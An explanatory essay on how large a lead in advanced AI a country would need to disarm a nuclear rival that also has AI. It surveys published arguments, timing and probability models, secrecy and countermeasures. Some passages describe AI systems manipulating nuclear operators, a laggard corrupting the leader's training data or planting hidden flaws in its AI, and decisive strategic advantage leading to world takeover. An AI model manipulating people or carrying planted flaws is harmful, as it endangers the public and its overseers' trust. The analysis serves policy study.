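# How large an AI lead a disarming strike would need against a nuclear rival that also has advanced AI

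## What a disarming strike requires, and what it means to be ahead in AI

A disarming strike is an attack meant to leave a nuclear-armed country unable to retaliate at a level the attacker would find unacceptable. Military planners have studied such strikes since the Cold War, but no government has attempted one against a nuclear rival. The usual explanation is second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. If both sides have it, whichever strikes first risks its own destruction, and who has more warheads matters little.

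Second-strike capability also limits what strong countries can do to weaker ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the point in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers global risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, he said, yet Washington has to be careful on any matter that Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. If advanced AI let one country disarm another, that limit would go. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think this could happen but call it far from obvious. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

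A country with better AI could fail to disarm its rival for two different reasons. Its lead might be too small, so that the rival counters each move in time. Or the task might be too hard for anyone's AI, in which case the size of the lead doesn't matter. Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons is about which parts of a disarming strike only require being better than the rival, and which require a fixed level of ability no matter how far behind the rival is.

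### Three ways to take away a second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, describes three ways an attacker could avoid retaliation. It can destroy the rival's weapons before they launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike" if it destroys all of them. It can disable command and communications, so that crews with working missiles never receive a valid order to fire. Or it can build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches.

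Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not on any network, so an AI trying to cut the command links by hacking would have to attack the systems that carry launch orders. Governments have backups for those systems. Russia, for example, keeps a few Sirena-M missiles, which apparently carry a launch-code transmitter in place of a warhead. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might also let more people order a launch, or set its arsenal to fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling. Both measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, but they would also make it harder for an attacker to win by cutting off the capital's communications.

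Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, treats missile defence as a way to make up for an imperfect strike, since better interceptors let the attacker miss more of the rival's missiles. Even so, he lists several things the attacker must achieve at the same time. It has to find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and stop the missiles that escape. It also has to prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires on evidence of an incoming attack, before anything has landed. The last obstacle is political, since leaders have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

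### Where the weapons are

The counts below are estimates for early 2026. The American and Chinese figures come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The split of Russian missiles between silos and vehicles comes from the Federation of American Scientists' table of Russian forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

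| | Silos for intercontinental missiles | Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | Missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | Nuclear bombers | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | none | 14 (280) | 65 | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 126 | 198 | 13 (208) | 60 | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| China | 343, not all loaded | 132 | 6 (72) | 20 | perhaps 34 | 620 |

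"Deployed" here means on a missile or at a base with operational forces. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of some 4,000 kilometres, and perhaps a third of them have a nuclear role. The DF-26 can't reach the American mainland, but an attacker that wanted to protect its allies and bases in Asia would have to find these launchers too.

Silos can't be hidden, but they are hard to eliminate because only something close to a direct hit will destroy one, there are many of them, and their missiles can be fired quickly. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning. According to its 2025 report, which Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Pimpale points out that a missile fired from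 a submarine on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the warning came as quickly for that kind of missile, China's leaders would have six or seven minutes to decide and fire. The Pentagon also thinks that China has put missiles into somewhat more than 100 of its new silos, and an attacker that couldn't tell which silos were full would have to hit every new silo.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that are easy to destroy once they are found. They survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that at least five of Russia's mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites.

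Ballistic missile submarines survive by staying hidden, and most analysts think they are the weapons safest from attack while they are at sea. But two of Russia's 13 are typically in maintenance, and a submarine tied up at a pier is about as easy to hit as a building. The Pentagon describes China's patrols as "near-continuous", which suggests that at least one submarine is at sea most of the time, and perhaps not many more.

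Bombers are the easiest targets because they stand on known airfields and survive only by leaving. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two bases. Satellite images since then show that Russia has largely scattered its other heavy bombers, the Tu-160s. A strike that destroys only part of a nuclear force can therefore lead its owner to disperse the rest.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face few weapons that were ready to fire, and its main targets would be the storage sites. In a crisis China would presumably bring warheads and missiles together, which would make a disarming strike much harder. Estimates of the arsenal are also uncertain. The same team could match the Pentagon's count of more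 than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. An attacker would have better intelligence than these researchers, but a disarming strike would depend on that intelligence being accurate.

None of this protection is guaranteed to last. Years before current AI systems existed, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals.

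### Why nearly all is not enough

Suppose an attacker must destroy a rival's N weapons and has the same chance p of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is p^N, which falls quickly as N grows. If p is 95%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying all of 10 submarines, but only about a 0.6% chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers. On average, five of the launchers would survive.

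It is more useful to start with the desired chance of overall success and calculate how reliably the attacker must destroy each target. For a 90% chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. China's 132 mobile launchers would require 99.92% and Russia's 198 would require 99.95%. Submarines look easier by this measure because there are fewer of them, with six requiring about 98.3% each, but a surviving submarine matters far more than a surviving launcher.

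The threat from a surviving submarine depends on how many warheads it carries. Winter-Levy gives a maximum of about 200, but actual loads are lower. A Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about four warheads each, or about 64 in all. If one escaped and fired everything, a missile defence with a 95% chance of stopping each warhead would have about a 4% chance of stopping them all, and on average three would get through. At 99% per warhead, the chance of stopping them all rises to about 53%. Hitting the missiles before they release their warheads would help, because there would be only 16 targets, and a 95% defence would stop them all about 44% of the time. A Chinese submarine is a much smaller problem because it carries 12 missiles with one warhead each.

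The requirement is lower if the attacker will accept some damage. An attacker willing to let three launchers out of 100 survive would need about a 98.2% chance of destroying each one to have a 90% chance of success. That allows roughly 17 times as many misses as the 99.9% needed to destroy all 100 with the same confidence. Three of Russia's Yars launchers could still send nine warheads, and whether any government would accept even one is disputed. Anyone who argues that a disarming strike is impossible because perfection is impossible is assuming that no government would.

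These calculations also assume that the attempts to destroy each target succeed or fail independently, which is surely wrong. The attacker would use the same sensors and software on every target, so its failures would tend to occur together. Suppose the average chance of destroying each of the 10 submarines is still 95%, but the method works perfectly nine times out of ten, and one time out of ten the rival has found a counter that cuts the chance to 50% per submarine. The chance of destroying all 10 rises from 60% to about 90%, while the average number of survivors stays at half a submarine. In the bad case, though, about five submarines survive, which with Russian loads means some 320 warheads.

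Correlated errors therefore make the strike more likely to succeed completely and much worse when it fails. Better equipment and more practice reduce independent errors, but years of tracking submarines successfully give the attacker little evidence about a countermeasure that the rival is saving for a war. AI seems well suited to helping the rival cause this kind of failure, because one good decoy design, or one way of fooling a widely used detection program, can spoil the search for every boat at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's weapons were. The calculations suggest that the president should worry mostly about whether the system could be wrong about all of them in the same way.

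The first explosion warns the rest of the rival's forces, so the strike has to reach all its targets within minutes of each other. The attacker therefore has to know where all the rival's submarines are at the same time. Finding each one once a month would be difficult, and it still would not be enough.

### What "ahead" can mean

People who say that one country leads another in AI may mean any of three things, and for nuclear weapons, a lead in one sense does not imply a lead in the others.

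One measure of an AI lead is the calendar lead, which is how long the laggard (the nuclear-armed rival that is somewhat behind) needs to reach the leader's present AI capability. Another is the difference in what the two sides' models can do on the same day. A six-month lead can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast, but may hardly matter when progress is slow. The difference also depends on the task. A model that is far better at writing software may be only slightly better at picking a submarine out of ocean noise, because the sensor could be the limit there.

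The two sides would fight with their deployed forces, however, so a lead in AI models would count only once it had been turned into satellites, drones, interceptors and trained crews. The time this takes, the fielding time, has been long for strategic weapons. Russia's newest missile submarines have each taken about eight years from keel laying to delivery, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware far cheaper to develop and build, which might shorten such delays, but he too puts the effect in the mid-2030s.

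The same calendar lead in AI may or may not open a window of vulnerability, a period in which the leader's new means of attack works and the laggard's counter does not yet exist. Suppose the leader invents a way to find mobile launchers but needs five years to put up the satellites. The laggard's AI reaches the same level six months later and works out how to fool the method, and the laggard then takes two years to equip its launchers. The counter is ready two and a half years before the satellites are, so the leader's real advantage in AI never becomes an advantage in forces. Now suppose the new method is a cyber attack that the leader can use after a month. The laggard again trails by six months and then needs three more to repair its systems, which leaves it vulnerable for eight months.

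Pimpale's case for the attacker depends on the leader's costs falling while the rival's do not. That is reasonable if the rival has no advanced AI. But a rival that is six months behind gets similar savings six months later, and it can spend them on decoys, tunnels, backup transmitters and better defended networks. Its job may also be easier, since it only has to save a few weapons. However, it has to notice the threat in time and pick the right counter, and some counters, such as new submarines, are slow to build. How long a lead, in calendar time, would the leader need over such a rival before it could expect to destroy or disable every weapon, or close enough to every one that it would dare to strike?

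## Arguments and scenarios: how long a lead their authors say is enough

Published answers range from a few months to several years. They come from essays and interviews and rest on reasoning about technology that does not exist yet. Such reasoning can expose contradictions and show what must be assumed for a short lead to be enough, but it can't show that six months is enough and three months isn't. The length needed depends on how quickly each side turns AI into working military forces, which no country has yet done with the kind of AI these writers have in mind.

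Much of the disagreement is about what the rival does in the meantime. Writers who think a shorter lead is enough tend to assume that the rival's military will change less from what it is today.

### Months or a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a short lead could be enough in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He means a lead in superintelligence, which he defines as AI systems much smarter than the best human scientists and running in enormous numbers. He argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A lead of "a couple years" would mean complete dominance, which he thinks would probably include the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. If AI improves itself very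 quickly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

Aschenbrenner describes the Gulf War as a case of a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At about ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the Gulf War gap, but a six-month lead would equal only about five years of ordinary progress. For a six-month lead to equal the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal, including the building and testing of weapons.

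He therefore bases his shortest lead on methods that need less construction. He suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down an older military by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with small drone swarms, or design biological weapons. Of these, hacking comes closest to disarming a nuclear rival. Threatening or killing its leaders would not stop a submarine crew that already had instructions. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

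The Gulf War is also a poor guide to how complete the victory would have to be, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could miss many targets and still win easily. Aschenbrenner's other example, an Iranian attack on Israel, has the same problem. He writes that Iran launched 300 missiles and that the defenders stopped "99%" of them. At that rate about three missiles get through, so a defense that works very well against conventional warheads could still allow a catastrophe if the warheads were nuclear.

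When he turns to nuclear forces specifically, the means are better sensors, very large numbers of mouse-sized drones that sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. All of this is possible in principle, as far as anyone knows. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a similar plan, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to jam the missiles' launch mechanisms, and expects it to miss some. He thinks dozens of warheads might still work. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.)

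### The rival's own AI

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the losing side is a "pre-superintelligence" military, and the submarines that the sensors find are the quietest *current* ones. These assumptions suit a rival without advanced AI, but they fit China badly for reasons he gives in the same chapter of Situational Awareness. He argues that China could build power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms behind American AI, and that it might even steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and start its own rapid improvement from there.

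The two-month lead he describes would fall far short of dominance. Both countries would keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence, neither would have time to make its AI safe, and whoever came out ahead would probably win only a pyrrhic victory. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a lead of months could be decisive, unless AI improves so fast that a country two months behind still has roughly human-level systems when the leader's are far beyond that. In that case the difference in ability matters, and the length of the lead is a poor measure of it. He would also like the leader to use some of its lead to work on safety, for example by pausing for six months, which would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months.

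Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is less sure that AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, and he gives no length of lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a very large number of AI systems that each match or exceed the best human experts. He worries that they might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to secure their arsenals better, but doubts anyone can know in advance which defences would work.

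Amodei assumes that the other country has no equivalent AI, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. He thinks that defences will be possible only with "comparably powerful" AI. He doesn't say how close counts as comparable, which is the most important question for a rival six months behind. In a footnote on cyber attack, he goes further and suggests that nobody could defend against the country with the most powerful AI, even if the technology favoured neither attack nor defence. Taken literally, this means that a lead of a week would be enough.

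Delaney disagrees, writing that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, he thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence or its standing as a great power. This seems the better view, at least for nuclear weapons. A defender can take launch systems off every network, as Delaney notes, and doesn't have to protect all its computers from hacking to keep a few missiles usable.

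A small lead could grow, however, because AI can help to build better AI, as Amodei, Delaney and Pimpale all point out. So far, leaked secrets have worked against this. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of his argument, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Other companies, including DeepSeek in China, soon had models that did the same. A laggard can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models. Pimpale suspects that the leaks will slow down once governments treat AI research as a matter of national security.

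Even a perfect copy of the leader's model might not make the two sides equal. Delaney suggests that China might have too little computing power to compete even with the same models, and Amodei puts China several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. If so, China could be months behind in the quality of its AI but years behind in how much work its AI can do. Redesigning a whole navy would take much more computing power than designing one good decoy, which might take little.

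Nuclear weapons give the country that is behind in AI time to catch up, since the leader can't safely attack until its new capabilities are ready. A state with its own AI industry can use that time to work on counters, but a state without one may be further behind at the end. The same American lead would therefore affect rivals differently. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models that are several years behind the best, because it has no significant AI industry and would not trust a foreign supplier with its military. Russia has weaker AI than China but a much stronger nuclear arsenal, so one figure for the necessary lead can't cover both.

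### From a lead in AI to a strike

Only Pimpale estimates how long the leader would need to prepare, putting the "breakout time" at two to five years from "a sufficient AI lead". This is the time the leader needs to build and deploy its forces once it is far enough ahead, not the size of the lead itself. He deliberately sets no fixed lead. Some of the technologies might work with a small one and others would need a very large one, and the smaller the lead, the harder it is to gain the advantage.

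The estimate also implies how long the laggard would have to respond. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. If that were the lead when the build-up began, China would match the leader's starting AI after seven months and then have between 17 and 53 months before the leader was ready. Pimpale argues that the leader's AI would have improved again by then, so it could defeat each new countermeasure faster than the laggard could invent the next. He accepts that at some point research has to wait for experiments, and better AI stops making it faster. If satellites need a year of testing, for example, redesigning them more quickly saves little time.

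His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, but it doesn't need superintelligence. He assumes that both the United States and China use this AI throughout their armed forces and defence industries. The laggard's costs would then fall too, so his cost argument depends on the leader being far enough ahead to keep the difference in costs large. He concludes that when the gap is small, the laggard's countermeasures can delay a strike or make it much less likely.

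Secrecy might shorten the lead a country needs for a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks such a strike would be easiest without warning in peacetime, before the rival has dispersed its forces. The attacker would have to hide its preparations, perhaps by passing off weapons in orbit as a data centre. A rival that suspected nothing would not start on countermeasures, so its own AI would not help it. But Pimpale also says the scheme depends on missile defence, and the constellation of about 100,000 space interceptors he has in mind seems very hard to hide.

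Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that rivals might not notice if the United States used better AI to sort through intelligence it was already collecting. If it filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, they would see it and have time to respond. A short lead is therefore most plausibly enough when the leader already has the necessary sensors and weapons and lacks only the software.

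He and Lalwani give no length of lead. They compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts, and they expect dangerous windows to open if the advantage develops faster than the state can adapt. They are sceptical because many counters need no advanced technology. A country can build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster to enlarge the area the attacker must search. If such counters work, a country that is behind may not need AI comparable to the leader's, though Amodei assumes it does. Experiments are needed to find out whether the counters work against much better AI.

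Winter-Levy also expects politics and institutions to slow the leading country down, even if the technology arrives overnight. The country would have to test its systems, rewrite its military doctrine, and persuade its government to take an enormous gamble. He says the time this would take is "unknowable". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, similarly complains that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass legislation. Slow government would delay the strike, but it could also delay the other side's defenses. A lagging country whose ministries took three years to approve new decoys could be vulnerable to a rival only a few months ahead.

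How long a lead is enough also depends on how much damage the leading country will accept. Winter-Levy describes two camps of nuclear strategists. The camp that is larger in universities holds that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The second camp, whose view American governments have long shared, favours damage limitation, which means reducing retaliation even without preventing it altogether. Strategists in this camp see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, so a shorter lead might look sufficient to them. Pimpale adds that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may tolerate more losses.

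Amodei raises the possibility that a country with an unbeatable drone army might invade a nuclear rival without disarming it first, betting that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. This would require a lead in conventional forces but not the ability to find submarines. However, all the rival's missiles would still work, and the attacker would be relying on the rival being too afraid to use them.

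### Sabotaging the leader's AI

The lagging state could attack the AI projects that threaten its weapons instead of hiding the weapons better. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone, and will stop it with cyber attacks on its data centres or, if necessary, physical attacks on computing and power facilities. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

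Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The claims are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (about 70%), that it then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%), and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he gives reasons for and against the prediction. For instance, an intelligence explosion that took months or years would give China time to notice and react, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

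A six-month delay would nearly cancel a seven-month lead but would shorten a two-year lead by only a quarter. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyber attack could together delay the leader by several months, and that its security measures in response would slow it further. The attacker might corrupt training data so that a model learned the wrong way to design lasers, or change a few of the thousands of settings that control a training run. Spies could meanwhile steal the leader's methods and speed up the laggard. Sabotage and theft conflict, however, because the laggard may lose the access it was using to steal if the leader detects the sabotage.

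Missiles would do more damage to data centres, but Pimpale expects that by the time a laggard was desperate enough to fire them, it would probably be too late. Destroying data centres interferes with training new models, but running an existing model takes relatively little computing power. Delaney's most extreme example is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but the laggard would be starting the kind of war its nuclear arsenal is meant to deter.

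Delaney also mentions that China might, with far fewer resources, plant hidden flaws in American AI systems or just claim to have done so. Either could matter more for a disarming strike than a few months' delay. The strike depends on an AI system's list of where the weapons are, and a president who suspected that China had tampered with the system would have good reason not to trust the list, however far ahead American AI was.

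A rival close behind the leader has less reason to attack or sabotage it. Delaney argues that if China expects to copy each American advance within months, it may decide that the United States will never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Russia can't compete in AI, so it may have more reason to turn to sabotage. Either country would have to act early. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expects states to have a strong incentive to disable enemy AI clusters before those clusters produce a lasting military advantage, because after that it would be too late.

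The positions compare as follows.

| | Lead said to be enough | Route to a disarming strike | Assumption about the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | A couple of years; months if AI improves very fast | Sensors, tiny drones and missile defence; hacking for the shortest lead | Its forces date from before superintelligence |
| Amodei | None given | Finding submarines, manipulating operators, hacking warning satellites | It has no comparable AI |
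| Delaney, on MAIM | None given; a week is too little | A growing AI lead, then economic and military superiority | It watches closely and may copy or sabotage |
| Pimpale | No fixed lead; two to five years to prepare once the lead is sufficient | Cheap satellites and interceptors, fast and accurate missiles | It has AI, but responds more slowly than the leader |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in 80,000 Hours | None given; AI progress must outrun adaptation | Combined sensor data or cyber attack, during a temporary window | It adapts, often by simple means |

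## Theory: when being ahead is enough and when an absolute threshold decides

Most of these writers don't say how long a lead must be, because that depends on how soon the leader can field its new means of attack and how soon the laggard can field a counter. A small timing model compares these two schedules. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so the months in it are not forecasts, but it shows which delays matter.

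Month 0 begins when the leader's AI becomes good enough to invent a new way of finding or disabling the laggard's weapons. The leader has the method working in the field at month B. The laggard notices the danger at month D and reaches the same AI capability at month L, so L is the calendar lead. The laggard needs C months to design and deploy a counter once it starts work, and C is shorter with the better AI it has from month L.

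The laggard can start on a countermeasure as soon as it notices, using the AI it already has, or it can wait for the better AI. The countermeasure is ready at D + C with the existing AI, or C months after the later of D and L with the better AI. A window of vulnerability opens only if B comes before the earlier of these two completion dates.

| Case (all figures in months) | B | D | L | C with older / newer AI | Counter ready | Window |
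|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites or sensors | 36 | 6 | 7 | 18 / 12 | 19 | none |
| Secret software | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 / 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Software that the laggard infers from its own AI | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 / 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Software that the leader reveals in a threat | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 / 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Software against a counter already in place | 2 | any | any | none | before 2 | none |

In the hardware case, the laggard sees the construction after six months. Its older AI could produce a counter by month 24, but if it waits one month for the newer AI, it will have one by month 19, 17 months before the leader is ready. A longer lead wouldn't help the leader, because the laggard could still use the older AI to produce a counter by month 24. If only the newer AI could produce one, the leader would need a lead of more than 24 months (B minus C).

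Pimpale estimates that the leader needs two to five years to prepare. By the same subtraction, if the counter takes 12 months and requires the newer AI, the lead has to exceed one to four years. That is close to Aschenbrenner's figure of a couple of years, but it depends as much on the counter as on the AI. If only a new class of submarine could restore the deterrent, and the submarines took eight years to build, a window for a strike would open even between countries with equal AI.

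The software case is almost the reverse. The leader is ready after two months and the laggard suspects nothing for a year, so the window lasts 13 months. The lead in AI has little effect on its length. With no lead, the window would still last 13 months if the laggard suspected nothing for a year. With a ten-year lead it would last 16, because the laggard would have built a counter with its older AI by month 18.

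A laggard with near-frontier AI can detect its own vulnerability in a way that a weaker country can't. At month 7 it can use its new AI to test whether its own launchers or networks have become easy to find or break into. If they have, it can assume that the leader has known for months. The window then shrinks to eight months, and its length now depends on the lead, because each extra month of lead delays the laggard's discovery by a month. The laggard could wrongly conclude that its forces are safe, though, if the leader has sensors that it can't imitate.

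Even a 13-month window may be less useful than it looks, because the windows for all parts of the rival's arsenal have to overlap. Suppose the secret software can find mobile launchers only until month 15, and the new sensors can't find submarines until month 36. The leader would never be able to destroy both at once. The slow institutions that Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours could also use up part of any window.

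Pimpale argues that the leader can defeat each counter faster than the laggard invents the next. That may well hold when both sides can see the results, but a good decoy leaves no sign that it has worked. After month 15, the leader is the one that has to notice something, and it will not start on a reply until it does, so the time it takes to notice adds a D to its own schedule.

### Secrecy

Since so much depends on when the laggard notices, a leader with a software advantage has a strong reason to keep it secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that some military capabilities stop working once the other side understands them. Unlike a new tank, a cyber attack may be useless once the enemy has learned of it and repaired the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets,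 who found countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

A capability of this kind works well for a surprise attack but poorly for threats. If the leader announces that it can switch off the laggard's missiles, the laggard may not believe it, and if the leader proves it, the laggard starts fixing the vulnerability that day. In the timing model, a threat at month 2 cuts the window from 13 months to six, and the laggard can disperse its forces within days. Green and Long (2019) find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. The leader has less reason to doubt this when its rival also has good AI.

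A state can partly get around this by revealing that a capability works while hiding how. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how they worked. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. A leader in AI might similarly show that it knew where a submarine was without revealing how it had found it. The rival would then know that it needed a countermeasure but not which one.

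Hiding how a capability works from the laggard can also delay the leader. Green and Long describe American war games in which officials hear only that some secret capability exists and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a capability will find it hard to make a plan that relies on it.

The leading state may also not know when its opportunity has passed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses it depended on in the mid-1980s. If so, a president could have counted on the programme a few years later without knowing that it no longer worked.

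### Fast counters and slow ones

The time a counter takes, C in the model, ranges from hours to many years. The fastest counters are orders to forces that already exist. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime and that most nuclear powers have only some of their missile submarines at sea. On alert, the launchers leave garrison, more submarines sail, and bomber crews prepare to take off. None of this requires better AI, and a government can order it on the suspicion that its enemy could find the weapons, without knowing how.

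Decoys, netting and shelters take months because they have to be made in quantity and crews have to practise with them. AI can shorten the design work more than the construction. New submarines and missiles take years, and a laggard that waits for a clear warning before ordering them will probably be too late.

Fast counters can protect a country while it works on slower ones. In the secret software case, the laggard notices at month 12 and needs three months for a proper repair. Dispersing its weapons could protect it during those three months. In the ten months before it noticed, it had no reason to disperse them, so it could have been protected only if it already kept part of its force on alert routinely. During the Cold War, the United States did this through Operation Chrome Dome, which kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air at all times.

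Launch on warning is also a fast countermeasure, but only for a country that already has the equipment. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States took until 1961 to get its early warning radars working and until 1970 to add satellites that could detect a missile's exhaust. A government that has both can adopt launch on warning by changing its orders.

Pimpale breaks a launch under attack into six steps. Sensors gather evidence of an attack and send it to the country's leaders, who work out what is happening. The leaders send launch orders and codes, and crews launch the missiles, which must then fly far enough away to escape the explosions. All of this has to happen before the attacker's warheads arrive, so an attacker can defeat the whole process by delaying any one step long enough.

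Whether a country has time to launch on warning depends mostly on where the attack comes from. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could reach a coastal target in less than five minutes. In a 2006 study that Pimpale discusses, Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. On those figures, launch on warning could save silo-based missiles from a strike by land-based missiles but not from one that began with submarines nearby.

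An attacker also can't be sure whether the other side's leaders would retaliate before the first warheads explode. A 1981 directive from Ronald Reagan's government says that the United States will not rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning, but also that Soviet planners should be left very uncertain about the American response. In 1997 an official at the National Security Council said the policy was to confirm actual detonations before retaliating. The Soviet Union generally planned to absorb an attack first, but in 2024 Vladimir Putin announced a policy that allows nuclear use on reliable information of a massive launch towards Russia. A Chinese military document also allows launch before the enemy's warheads explode. Pimpale suspects that all three countries might wait for at least one explosion in practice, but an attacker would have to strike without being sure of that.

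The quickest counters are also the most likely to start a war by accident. In 1967 a solar flare disabled the American warning radars, and officials briefly took it for Soviet jamming. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off a cloud as a missile launch. Pimpale also recounts a night in 1980 when Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was told by telephone that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to call President Carter, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm, caused by either an exercise tape in the wrong computer or a faulty chip.

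Launch on warning against missiles that arrive in ten minutes would leave no time to double-check the decision. Dispersal is also dangerous. Winter-Levy mentions launchers that drive faster and crash more, and crews that receive fewer messages because their commanders fear interception. A laggard might accept such risks for a few weeks in a crisis. Accepting them for years, because it suspects that the leader's AI has found a flaw the laggard can't identify, would be much worse and could hurt the leader as much as the laggard.

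### How a calendar lead becomes a difference in ability

Suppose AI ability doubles at a steady rate on some measure, such as the length of task that a model can complete by itself. If one country trails another by L months and the doubling time is T months, the leader's ability is 2^(L/T) times the laggard's. A seven-month lead therefore gives the leader about 3.4 times the laggard's ability if the doubling time is four months, and about 1.5 times if it is 12 months.

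Neither figure measures relative military capability. A model that can do programming tasks 3.4 times as long may find no more submarines than the older model did if sensors limit the search, but it may find all of them if the only obstacle was a program that the older model couldn't write.

Faster progress can also shorten the lead a group needs. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one group could gain enough power to take over the world even if AI arrived fairly gradually. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has plausibly been enough for such an advantage. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

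In 2021 he withdrew part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, but he had been wrong about how easily a leader could keep one. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in secret ideas. If a leader has 20 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, the leader is two years ahead. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times faster, the same 20 ideas give the leader a lead of only about ten weeks.

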